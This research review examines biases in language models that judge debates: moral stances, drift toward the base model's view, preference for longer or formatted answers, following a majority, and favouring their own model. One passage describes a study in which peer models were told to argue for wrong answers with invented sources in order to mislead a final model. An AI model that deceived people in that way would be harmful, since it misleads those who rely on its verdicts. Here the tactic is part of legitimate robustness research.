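In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues at Meta gave the same models both jobs. They used questions on which people disagree, including 143 moral dilemmas. One is whether doctors should take bone marrow from a patient, leaving that patient paralysed, to save four others from paralysis.

Five models first answered the questions directly, with the option of calling them debatable. Each model then judged answers that another copy of itself had written for each side, either by comparing the two or by scoring each separately from 0 to 10. Finally, each model judged three-round debates between two copies of itself. Ties were allowed throughout. The table shows how much the share of neutral responses to the moral dilemmas changed, in percentage points, compared with answering directly.

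| Model | Comparing two answers | Scoring each answer | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −45 | +13 | −57 |
| GPT-4o | −54 | −42 | −53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −34 | −4 | −30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −58 | −28 | −3 |
| Mistral 7B | −69 | −58 | −67 |

A model that calls a dilemma debatable when a user asks about it may therefore pick a side when it judges a debate on the same dilemma. Developers cannot assume that a model will judge impartially just because it gives balanced answers in conversation.

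The drop in neutrality does not prove that the models had been hiding a moral position, because judging who argued better is a different task from deciding what is right. Someone can think that the nurse's dilemma has no clear answer and still think that one debater argued it better.

Radharapu and colleagues also swapped the judges and the debaters independently. Averaged over all question types, Claude 3.5 Haiku called a tie in 8% to 11% of debates, whichever model was debating, and Llama 3.1 8B called one in 62% to 65%. Changing the judge could move the share of ties by more than 50 points, whereas changing the debaters moved a judge's share by at most 7.

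These figures do not fully support their conclusion that judges keep their initial stance. The share of debates a judge calls a tie measures how willing it is to take sides, and two judges with the same share could favour opposite sides in every debate they decide. A judge could also call ties at a steady rate while deciding the other debates entirely on their arguments.

Another of their tests suggests that a judge's stance doesn't fully determine its verdict. When GPT-4o had to compare one-word answers, such as "yes" and "no", it became extremely neutral, although a judge that simply backed its preferred answer could have chosen from the word alone. The instructions may explain part of this result, since judges had to look for qualities such as relevance and depth, which a single word lacks. Still, the judges' written explanations showed some recurring moral preferences. On moral dilemmas,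 they often reasoned in utilitarian terms, for example by favouring the option that saves more lives.

### When the debaters share the judge's leaning

A base model's leaning can also affect the verdict through the debaters. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) found in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* that simulated partisans drifted toward the view of the model that played them. They generated 40 Republican and 40 Democratic personas and had them debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Each persona rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10 before the debate and after each cycle of replies. The ratings were not added to the conversation, so no debater could react to them.

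Some debates included a third speaker, instructed only with "You are an American", to stand in for the base model's own view. This speaker's ratings hardly changed, while the partisans moved toward its position. When it leaned to one side, the partisan on the other side moved the most. The partisans drifted in the same direction even without the third speaker. Pairs of Republicans also became more moderate, whereas people who talk mainly to those who share their politics often become more extreme.

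To test whether the drift came from the base model's leaning or from better arguments on one side, Taubenfeld and colleagues changed that leaning. They had a partisan persona answer 100 political questions 20 times each and trained Mistral 7B on the 2,000 answers. The debaters then shifted toward the new leaning, although their persona prompts had not changed. These debates had no judge, and the models (GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B) are now old.

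If debaters drift toward their base model's own answer and the judge runs on the same base model, they may end up at the verdict the judge would have given before the debate, even if their personas began by rejecting it. Replacing the judge with another model will not restore the positions the debaters abandoned. To detect this drift, researchers would have to record the debaters' positions at the start and check whether they moved toward the base model's answer.

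Later work suggests that newer models hold on to an assigned belief more firmly, at least on factual questions. In 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, planting a false belief in Claude Sonnet 4 cut its pre-debate accuracy from about 85% to 13%, and reading a debate did not restore its original answers.

Discussion did move some of these judges' answers closer together. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 deliberated after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 3.9% to 15.3% among those with a false belief and fell from 97.1% to 84.7% among those with a true belief. If they had been returning to the base model's own knowledge, both groups should have become more accurate. The questions were factual and the prompt gave the judges their beliefs, so partisans in a long political debate may still behave as they did in 2024.

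### Does a judge's stance predict its verdict?

A direct test would record the moral positions of several judges, give them all the same transcripts, and see whether their positions predict their verdicts. No such test on moral debates appears to have been published.

The nearest equivalent is a factual experiment by Carro and colleagues, who planted different beliefs in the judges but kept the debates the same. After the debates, the accuracy gap between judges with true and false beliefs was 85 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4. Assuming the two groups were the same size, the gap was about 80 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 94 for GPT-5.2. A moral leaning acquired in training might have a much weaker effect.

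In another version of the same experiment, a single advocate argued for either the true or the false statement and answered the judge's questions. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when its belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when its belief was false. A single advocate weakened both beliefs, while a debate slightly strengthened them. One possible reason is that a debate always gives the judge arguments for what it already believes. If so, adding an opposing debater may protect a judge from being misled but also make its existing leaning harder to change.

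The 2025 study by Carro and colleagues shows a similar pattern on questions that were mostly moral. When Claude 3.5 Haiku judged a single advocate's case, its more common answer to a question made up 77.7% of its judgments on average, compared with 84.5% in simultaneous debates. The true difference is probably larger, because each question received only eight judgments with a single advocate, instead of 24, and a judge choosing at random would average 64% with eight judgments but 58% with 24. The study did not record Haiku's prior verdicts, so this is only indirect evidence about its leanings.

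That study also found that a description of the judge can influence which side debaters choose. Before some debates, a model chose which side to defend after reading a description of the judge, written to conflict with the model's own view. One description was of a vindictive person who approved of vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the described judge would favor, but rarely switched without a description. The actual judge had no such persona and had instructions to be objective. If debaters can choose their positions, telling them about the judge may remove a view from the debate before anyone has argued for it.

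Other evidence suggests that judges with different political views can agree. *PoliticsBench* (2026), a test of the political values that models express, used three judges from across the range it had observed: Grok-4.1 at the right end, GPT-4.1-mini at the left end, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet near the centre. Their scores for other models' political alignment agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But the judges were scoring how left-wing or right-wing a response was, and they could agree on that while disagreeing about whether the response was correct.

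Agreement can also come from a leaning that all the judges share. The three judges gave a clearly left-leaning test response an average score of +50.1, a clearly right-leaning one −62.3, and a balanced one +15.5. Either the balanced response leaned slightly left, or the judges placed the centre somewhere else. According to *MillStone* (2025), several earlier studies using political questionnaires found that models leaned broadly centre-left by US standards. Three models from different companies may therefore cover a smaller range of opinion than the words "left" and "right" imply, and swapping one for another would not reveal a leaning they share.

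Judges sometimes give up a correct answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B became more accurate on claims about Covid and the climate when a single adviser argued for the truth, and considerably less accurate when one misled them. These changes show that neither model always kept its prior verdict. GPT-4o did better with a stronger adviser, while strong and weak advisers influenced Qwen equally.

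### Is a leaning stable enough to predict verdicts?

A judge's moral leaning can predict its verdicts only if the leaning stays the same when the case is presented differently. The two Berkeley researchers, van Nuenen and Sachdeva, tested this in a separate study without debates, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026). They gave 2,939 Reddit dilemmas to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, then altered how each story was told without changing the conflict.

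To measure how much the verdicts varied without any changes, they asked each model about 200 of the dilemmas 15 times. If *p*<sub>k</sub> is the share of answers that gave verdict *k*, the normalised entropy over the five verdicts is

NE = −(1/log 5) Σ<sub>k</sub> *p*<sub>k</sub> log *p*<sub>k</sub>

This measure is 0 if the model always gives the same verdict and 1 if it gives all five verdicts equally often. It averaged 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude, 0.093 for Qwen and 0.157 for DeepSeek, so all four models were fairly consistent when the question stayed the same.

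Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing an irrelevant detail, changed 7.5% of the verdicts, which is within the 4% to 13% that changed even without edits. Retelling the story from another point of view, for example in the third person, changed 24.3%. Debaters do something similar when they turn a nurse's own account of her dilemma into a case for or against reporting. A judge may therefore depart from its prior verdict because of how the debaters tell the story, even if neither offers a new moral reason.

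The format of the question mattered even more. On a sample of 1,200 stories, verdicts from differently structured prompts agreed only 67.6% of the time. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a prompt with no instructions, all three formats produced the same verdict in just 35.7% of cases. The sample contained equal numbers of four verdicts, which probably made it harder to judge than an ordinary mix, and another model had to sort the free-form answers into categories. Even so, a political or moral questionnaire may be a poor guide to how a model will judge a debate, because the format is so different.

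The less consistent a model's verdicts were when it was given the same dilemma repeatedly, the more often they changed after an edit, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.71 across the four models. Researchers can therefore estimate in advance which of a judge's verdicts are likely to be stable by asking it about each case several times. Verdicts changed most often for stories in which nobody was to blame.

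Broad ethical labels are less useful. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave many models 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. A classifier model sorted the reasons given into 16 types, each either consequentialist (concerned with results, such as saving the most lives) or deontological (such as protecting the vulnerable). The measure of leaning is

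CDGap = share of consequentialist reasons − share of deontological reasons

The measure runs from −1 to +1. Models differed considerably, and the smaller models in a family tended to be more consequentialist. Every model's reasons also varied with the dilemma. They were more consequentialist when the groups differed in size and more deontological when the groups were the same size, and this difference was greater in more capable models. Dilemmas about age produced the most consequentialist reasons, and dilemmas about gender produced the most deontological.

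Models that reasoned before choosing gave mostly deontological reasons, while explanations written after the choice shifted toward consequentialist ones. A judge's explanation may therefore reflect the order of its instructions more than any Kantian or utilitarian leaning of its own. A judge that cites the number of lives saved only when the groups differ in size may still be consistent, because numbers can't settle a choice between equal groups for a consequentialist or anyone else.

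Contradictions are better evidence of an unstable leaning. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether models stay consistent within one school of ethics. They asked each model three related questions about a single scenario under deontology, utilitarianism or virtue ethics (which asks what a person of good character would do). Gemini-based programs and human annotators then translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. In the nurse's case, one answer might say that she must report the error, written O(*r*), and another that she may keep quiet, written P(¬*r*). These answers contradict each other because an obligation to report rules out permission not to.

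The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the scenario and the school. The three models had only 7 to 20 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better. Some apparent contradictions may also have been reasonable, because the questions differed slightly in the moral tension they raised. Still, instructing a model to judge "as a deontologist" doesn't guarantee verdicts that a deontologist could consistently hold.

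A model's answer to a particular dilemma, given in a fixed format, is therefore a more promising predictor than any general description of its ethics. A judge that usually favours duties may have no settled view on whether the nurse should report the error, while one that usually weighs consequences may be certain that she should.

### Bias or moral competence?

One can object that having moral views is part of being a competent judge. Suppose a skilled debater argues that a hospital may experiment on patients without telling them, and the opponent argues badly. A judge does well to reject the proposal because the patients have not consented, since a judge that sided with whoever argued better would be easy to manipulate.

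A judge also needs some moral views to reach a verdict. In the nurse's case, a judge that accepts both debaters' points still has to decide which matters more. *Consistency Is Not Validity* observes that many dilemmas depend on how values are ranked, for example whether preventing serious harm outweighs keeping a promise, and that no formal check constrains the judge's choice. The user can set the weights instead, as in Giovannelli and Kent's framework, but then the user is making the moral decision.

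The objection refutes the idea that a good judge would have no moral views, but it doesn't show that current models are competent judges. When GPT-4.1 blames one person and Gemini blames another, at least one of them is wrong if the dilemma has a single right answer. If it has several acceptable answers, a judge has little reason to impose its own on debaters who chose a different one. Moral insight is an even less plausible explanation when a model changes its verdict after the same events are retold in the third person.

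A competent judge must also recognise good arguments. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) had models rate arguments for and against two US policies that an earlier study had classified as strong or weak. Only o3-mini and a Mistral model gave ratings that partly matched the classification on drilling, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash did on the DREAM Act, an immigration proposal. These are political arguments rather than moral dilemmas, and a model may disagree with the classification for good reasons. But an unchanged verdict doesn't show that a judge is competent if the judge cannot tell strong arguments from weak ones.

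Researchers could test a judge's competence by comparing easy and hard cases. A good judge should reject secret experiments on patients even when the debater defending them is much more skilled, but should be more open to argument about the nurse. A judge that is equally hard to persuade in both cases is probably following its leaning whether or not that leaning is well founded, while one that gives way in both has too little moral judgment to be trusted with the verdict.

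Whether a competent judge should decide the outcome depends on what the debate is for. Suppose a hospital simulates a panel of six staff and patients to discuss the nurse's case. Four end up against reporting, but the judge rules that she should report because the patient has a right to know. If the hospital wants the best answer, it should consider the judge's reason on its merits and not discount it because the judge held this view before the debate. People consult experienced colleagues because those colleagues already have views.

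If the hospital wants to find out what people in those roles would conclude, the same ruling is a mistake even if it is morally right, because the panel did not reach it. A high override rate is then a fault in itself, as is a summary that gives less space to one party's case. The hospital would do better to set a decision rule in advance or report that the panel split four to two. It would also have to check that the personas had kept the views they were meant to represent.

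Many simulated moral debates use one verdict to give both the panel's position and the judge's own opinion, so the reader can't tell whose conclusion it is. The judge could instead state the panel's position, then give its own opinion separately, alongside the verdict it reached before the debate. The hospital would then know that the panel opposed reporting and that the judge favoured it both before and after the debate.

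## Does the judge follow the longer argument or the larger group?

The length of an argument or the number of debaters who support it could sway even a judge with no prior view of the nurse's case. If one debater writes three paragraphs in favour of reporting the error and the other writes a sentence against it, the judge may favour the longer text. If four of six debaters oppose reporting, the judge may side with them because they are the majority.

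### Why length is hard to study

A judge that prefers a longer argument isn't necessarily biased, because the longer argument may contain more reasons. Suppose a debater writes, "The patient has a right to know about the wrong dose." A longer version might add that it was her body and her treatment, and that nobody is entitled to keep the truth from her, which mostly repeats the same reason. Another might add a new reason, that her doctors will need to know about the dose if she falls ill later. Preferring the repetitive version to the original shows verbosity bias, but preferring the version with the new reason may just be good judgment.

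A fair test of whether the judge favors longer arguments has to vary length while holding content fixed. It also needs some cases in which the longer text is better, to check that the judge notices when the shorter one leaves out something important. Ordinary debates provide neither, since debaters who write more usually also argue more. Elasky and colleagues name verbosity bias as a concern for models that judge debates but did not test for it.

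### Longer speeches in debates

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried to improve their debaters, partly by having a critic model comment on an argument before the debater revised it. The revised arguments won more often, but they were also much longer, so it was unclear whether they were any better.

The debates were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Each debater defended one of two answers to a comprehension question and could quote from the story. To test the effect of length, Khan and colleagues told debaters built on GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. They ran a tournament over 291 questions with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and gave each debater an Elo rating, a measure of skill borrowed from chess. If two debaters have ratings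 *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub>, the first should win a share of their debates equal to

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>2</sub> − *E*<sub>1</sub>)/400</sup>)

Equal ratings predict that each debater wins half the time, and a lead of 100 points predicts that the stronger one wins 64%.

Ratings rose with word count, and Khan and colleagues concluded that the judge favoured longer arguments even when they were worse. But they did not hold content fixed, and they acknowledged that verbosity bias is hard to separate from argument quality. The judge could not read the story, so a longer argument with more quotations may also have given it more evidence.

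In response, the researchers asked debaters in the main experiments for 100 words and rejected any argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. One debater could still write twice as much as the other. The judge also doesn't see whatever debaters leave out to stay within the limit.

Other superficial features also affected judges of that generation. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 tended to favour the side labelled "B" over the side labelled "A". The model also favoured whoever spoke last, choosing the side in favour of the motion in 61% of debates when that side closed and 33% when the other side did.

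### The same answer at two lengths

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, came closer to holding content fixed, though with pairs of answers rather than debates. The test used 50 questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, general facts and following instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer to each and then an expanded version that was meant to add detail but no new facts. The two versions averaged 64 and 178 words. Five judge models compared them and could call a tie, which Soumik treated as the correct response. The length score is

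*b* = *P*(prefers the longer answer) − *P*(prefers the shorter answer)

A judge that always chooses the longer answer scores +1, and one that always chooses the shorter scores −1.

To create cases in which the longer text really was better, Soumik cut each of 25 thorough answers, which averaged 485 words, to about 40% of its length. A good judge should choose the complete version. The table shows the results with a plain prompt and the length scores under two of the remedies Soumik tried.

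| Judge | Length score, plain prompt | With step-by-step reasoning | With the combined remedy | Chose the complete answer, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

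With the plain prompt, three of the five judges favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter one. Claude chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one in 50 pairs, which could easily be chance. Chance can't easily explain the larger scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite leaning toward shorter answers, Claude still chose the complete answer every time.

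In 16 of the 50 pairs, the version meant to be padded was shorter than the original, so Soumik scored each choice by actual length rather than by which version was meant to be padded.

The combined remedy has the judge score both answers on five criteria and reason step by step before choosing. It then repeats the comparison with the answers in reverse order, and differing verdicts count as a tie. Soumik compared the judges' choices with human preferences on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. The remedy raised agreement with people from 58% to 69.5% for Claude, from 63.5% to 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 65% to 69.5% for Llama. It made little difference for the other two judges.

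Yet the more elaborate prompt also raised the length score of every judge except Gemini 2.5 Pro. Soumik suggests that it may make longer answers seem more thorough. The criteria could contribute, since they include completeness and depth of reasoning, and a padded answer can look better on both. The people whose preferences served as the standard may also have liked longer answers.

None of the remedies, including the simpler ones, reduced the preference for length in every judge. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised the length score of four judges and left the fifth unchanged. Reversing the order alone changed the scores by at most 0.16, and it produced a statistically significant gain in agreement with people only for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Scoring by criteria alone changed agreement by about two points or less. Adding more judges may not solve the problem either, since judges who discuss a case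 may reinforce one another's preferences.

Formatting had a larger effect than length. When the same content was presented as plain prose and with headings, bullet points and bold type, four judges strongly preferred the formatted version, scoring from +0.40 to +0.76 on the same kind of scale, while GPT-4o scored +0.10. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time. The preference was weaker for creative writing than for technical subjects, so it may also be weaker for moral arguments. Requiring all debaters to write plain prose is still an easy precaution.

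Soumik ran these tests between April and June 2025, and none of them concerned ethics. But the judges clearly differed in their preference for length, and changing the prompt could alter it. Researchers who want to know whether their own judge has this bias need to test it with the prompt they will use in the debate.

### One long argument or several short ones

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, tested both argument length and group size. Five models, called peers, each answer a question and give a reason. A final model reads the five responses and chooses an answer. Some peers have instructions to argue for the same wrong answer, using invented sources if that helps, while the others try to answer correctly. The peers never reply to one another, so this is not a debate, but the final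 model's job resembles that of a judge reading a panel's closing statements.

All the questions had answer keys. Some came from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and some asked whether a request needed a software tool or which tool to use. The rest came from BBQ, a test for social stereotypes, in which a short text describes two people and the question is which of them did something. For half of the BBQ questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, and the correct response is that one cannot know.

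To test length, Ko and colleagues used a single wrong peer and lengthened its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs. The effect was largest when Qwen2.5 14B played every role, the questions were about race or ethnicity, and the text contained the answer. Accuracy on these questions fell from 91.4% to 81.2% as the wrong argument grew from about 58 words to 253. On the corresponding questions about gender, it fell from 81.4% to 71.9%. Accuracy barely changed when the text left the answer open. On MMLU-Pro, the longer argument lowered accuracy by less than 3 percentage points in every group of subjects.

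In one example, the text describes a man and a woman at a crisis centre for victims of domestic violence. The man has just started getting counselling, and the woman is "an experienced therapist who was able to help". The question is who provides the counselling. One peer wrongly argued, over five sentences, that the text didn't contain enough information to answer. The final model agreed, although several other peers had briefly given the correct answer.

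These results show that writing more can help a debater whose answer is wrong. They do not separate the effect of length from that of invented evidence, because a longer argument had room for more of it.

To test whether the final model follows the larger group, Ko and colleagues kept every argument to one sentence and varied how many of the five peers were wrong. The table gives the final model's accuracy on the questions about race or ethnicity whose answer was in the text. Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o each read arguments from peers built on the same model as themselves. o4-mini, which reasons before answering, read arguments from wrong peers built on GPT-4o.

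| Wrong peers out of five | Qwen2.5 14B | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 91.4% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 73.4% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 48.4% | 79.2% | 88.4% |
| 4 | 32.6% | 59.7% | 82.6% |
| 5 | 24.2% | 51.6% | 71.7% |

GPT-4o and o4-mini withstood one or two wrong peers, but their accuracy dropped once most peers were wrong. GPT-4o answered 99% of these questions correctly on its own, but gave up the right answer on about a fifth of them when three of the five peers were wrong. It did so even though the text contained the right answer and the other two peers had almost certainly pointed it out.

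Following a wrong majority is the opposite failure to overriding a correct one. In these tests, a model facing three wrong peers could answer correctly only by overriding them, so a higher override rate was better. GPT-4o overrode the majority in 79% of cases and Qwen2.5 14B in 48%.

The results were different when the text left the answer open. With three wrong peers, GPT-4o still said the answer could not be known in 88% of the questions about race or ethnicity, but this fell to 47% with four and 24% with five. Reasoning gave less protection here, since o4-mini was already down to 67% with three. A large majority might similarly push a judge of moral debates into taking a side when it could have ruled the question unsettled. The parallel is loose, though, because a moral question may have an answer even when people disagree about it.

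Some of the pressure to follow the majority came from the instructions. They told the final model to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain its choice, and its system prompt asked it to combine the peers' views into one conclusion. A model with those instructions may treat its task as reporting the peers' consensus. When Ko and colleagues asked for explanations in a few further cases, Qwen2.5 14B justified one wrong answer by noting that most of the responses supported it. Instructing the judge to decide for itself might help, but it could also lead to more mistaken overrides, such as those GPT-4o made when He and colleagues let it overturn majorities.

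Ko and colleagues suggest that one long-winded peer can be as disruptive as a larger group. Their figures support this for Qwen2.5 7B. On the questions in the table, it lost 3.1 percentage points when the one wrong argument grew to three paragraphs and 2.5 when a second peer was also wrong. But Qwen2.5 14B lost 10 points with the longer argument and 18 with the second wrong peer.

For Qwen2.5 14B, the number of wrong peers seems to have mattered more than the amount of text they wrote. If the correct peers' sentences were about as long as the wrong peer's single sentence, one wrong peer's three-paragraph argument made up roughly half of what the final model read, while two wrong peers with a sentence each made up only 40%. The two wrong peers still did more damage. The comparison isn't exact, because the second wrong peer also replaced a correct one.

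The quality and style of the wrong arguments also affected accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B answered 29.9% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly when its three wrong peers ran on the same model, and 22.6% when they ran on Qwen2.5 14B. The 14B peers also misled it slightly more than GPT-4o peers did, which Ko and colleagues attribute to the similarity between models of one family. Appeals to expertise, logic or emotion lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B by up to 7 points on BBQ questions with no answer in the text, but had no effect when the text contained the answer. The text of a moral dilemma seldom contains the answer, so judges of moral debates may be more exposed to such appeals.

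Following a majority can be reasonable, because agreement is good evidence when several people reach the same answer independently and each is usually right. In a simulated debate, however, the developer chooses the personas. A panel of four nurses and two patients may oppose reporting the error, while a panel of two nurses and four patients may favour it. A judge that follows the majority would then return whichever verdict the developer's choice of personas had made likely.

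When six debaters split four to two and all write equally long arguments, the larger side also writes twice as many words. A judge that favors that side could be responding to the number of debaters or to the length of their combined argument. To find out which, researchers could let each of the two minority debaters write twice as much, so that both sides have the same number of words.

### Do some moral positions need more words?

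Equal word limits may be unfair to some moral positions. A debater can state the main case for reporting the error in one sentence: the patient has a right to know. The case against reporting depends on several claims. The colleague would probably lose his job, other nurses would hear about it and hide their own mistakes, the hospital would then fail to correct the causes, and later patients would suffer more than this one gains from the truth. If the debater leaves out any of these claims, the conclusion no longer follows.

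Weighing consequences may take more words than stating a flat prohibition or a simple duty. This is an inference from how the arguments work, not an experimental finding, and it will not hold in every case. For example, "It saves four more lives" is a short argument about consequences, while a Kantian may need several paragraphs to explain why the act is still wrong.

If the inference about the nurse's case is right, a judge that favours long arguments would tend to side with the debater who opposes reporting when neither debater has a length limit. A strict limit would tend to help the other debater, because the opponent of reporting would have to leave out part of the argument. The judge could then appear to favour consequentialism when it is really favouring length, or appear to favour duties because of the limit.

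Researchers can try to separate these effects by adding a term for length to the logistic model of the judge's verdict:

logit *P*(A) = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>(*s* − 1/2) + *b*<sub>2</sub>*p* + *b*<sub>3</sub> ln(*L*<sub>A</sub>/*L*<sub>B</sub>)

As before, *s* is the share of debaters who favour answer A and *p* is the judge's prior verdict. *L*<sub>A</sub> and *L*<sub>B</sub> are the total numbers of words written for each answer, and *b*<sub>3</sub> measures how strongly the verdict follows length. Suppose *b*<sub>3</sub> is 0.5 and the debaters for A write twice as many words as those for B. The last term is then 0.5 × ln 2, or 0.35, which would raise a 50% chance of a verdict for A to 59%.

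This works only if the relative lengths vary. If the case against reporting were always twice as long as the case for it, the last term would be the same in every debate, and the regression could not separate its effect from *b*<sub>0</sub>, the judge's constant lean toward one answer.

For the nurse's case, researchers could have one model write each side's argument at 100 words and at 300, then show the judge all four pairings. If the judge sides with the 300-word argument whenever the other has 100 words, it is responding to the difference in length or to what the extra words contain. Checking whether the longer versions add new reasons would help tell these apart. If the case against reporting loses when both sides have 100 words but wins when both have 300, 100 words were probably too few to make that argument.

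## Does the judge favour arguments written by its own model?

A judge that runs on the same base model as one of the debaters may side with that debater for several reasons. Suppose model X argues that a nurse should report an error, model Y argues that she should not, and a judge built on X rules for reporting. X may have argued better, in which case any competent judge would have ruled the same way. The judge may also have found X's argument convincing because it was written much as the judge would have written it. Or the judge may, like X, give the most weight to the patient's right to know, in which case it would have accepted the same argument from Y.

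A judge is not biased if it sides with an argument because it is better. But a judge that prefers familiar writing can show self-preference bias, because a model's own text is usually the most familiar to it. A judge can also be swayed by an argument because it shares the opinion expressed, whichever model wrote it.

### The 2023 verdict counts

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang and colleagues counted how often the judge chose each side in 200 debates under each of four arrangements.

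| Judge | Affirmative | Negative | Affirmative wins | Negative wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 87 | 104 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 67 | 124 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 52 | 136 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 120 | 77 | 3 |

The negative side had an advantage even when GPT-4 played every role, so a fair comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 has to combine results from debates with each model on each side. GPT-4 won 256 of 400 debates, 136 as the negative side and 120 as the affirmative. GPT-3.5 won 129, and 15 were ties. Liang and colleagues concluded that the judge preferred the side that used the same model as the judge.

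The counts don't prove that the judge favoured its own model, because GPT-4 was also the stronger model. The debates were apparently about translating ambiguous words. When each model worked alone on that task, human raters scored GPT-4 at 3.41 out of 5 and GPT-3.5 at 3.14. On the arithmetic questions, GPT-4 alone answered 51% correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 26%. An unbiased judge would therefore have favoured GPT-4 too, but nobody knows how often. If GPT-4 deserved to win 280 of the 400 debates, for example, the judge was biased against its own model.

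GPT-3.5 could have helped to settle the question by judging the mixed debates too, but in these counts it judged only debates between two copies of itself. If it had also given GPT-4 about 256 wins, the likely explanation would be that GPT-4 argued better. If it had given GPT-4 only 200 wins, at least one judge was probably favouring its own model.

### A crossed design

In a crossed design, every model judges every model's arguments. Suppose models X and Y debate 400 times, each taking the affirmative side in half of them. A judge built on X and a judge built on Y then each read all 400 transcripts. The following figures are invented.

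| Judge | X wins | Y wins |
|---|---|---|
| X | 260 (65%) | 140 (35%) |
| Y | 220 (55%) | 180 (45%) |

Self-preference can be measured by comparing the two judges' verdicts on the same debater. X won 65% of the debates under its own judge and 55% under Y's, so sharing a model with the judge raised its win rate by 10 percentage points. Each judge's results are misleading on their own, because both judges may favour X for arguing better. The X judge favours X by 30 points, which looks like strong self-preference, and the Y judge favours X by 10 points, which looks like none.

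Two models are not enough to show which judge is biased. Without ties, every debate that X doesn't win goes to Y, so Y's share also differs by 10 points between the judges. The X judge may overrate X, the Y judge may overrate Y, or both may be biased. A third judge unrelated to either model could help. If it gave X 64% of the debates, most of the bias would probably come from the Y judge.

On a moral question, the debaters also have to swap positions. If X always argued for reporting the error and the X judge favoured reporting anyway, researchers would mistake that opinion for self-preference. They therefore need four debates about the nurse, in which each model argues each answer once as the first speaker and once as the second. A judge that favours reporting then helps X and Y equally often. Both judges decide all four debates, which gives eight verdicts.

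Swapping positions doesn't remove the effect of every opinion the judge shares with its own model, because two models may give different reasons for the same answer. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates, GPT-4.1 appealed more often to autonomy, while Claude and Gemini appealed more often to empathy. A judge may favour its own model's arguments because both give such values the same weight, not because it recognises the writing.

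Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, ran a crossed design with four families of open models, though not with debates. A judge from each family compared responses from every pair of families to 194 general prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed its own text, so the study measured a preference for the judge's family. Judge *j*'s average support for family *c* is

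*P*(*j*, *c*) = 1/2 + *b*<sub>c</sub> + *γ*<sub>jc</sub>

Here *b*<sub>c</sub> is the family's general strength and *γ*<sub>jc</sub> is any extra support from this particular judge. Comparing a judge's support for its own family *f* with its support for the other three families gives 4/3 × (*b*<sub>f</sub> + *γ*<sub>ff</sub>), which mixes strength with bias. Comparing its support for *f* with the other three judges' support for *f* gives 4/3 × *γ*<sub>ff</sub>, because strength cancels out. The table shows both comparisons. A response that won in only one of the two orders counts as half a win.

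| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference between judges (points) | Own judge's preference over other families (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

In the last column, Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi unbiased mostly because Qwen wrote the strongest responses and Yi the weakest. When Awuni and colleagues compared judges instead, Qwen and Yi had the same lift of 7.6 points. The average across the four families was 6.7 points.

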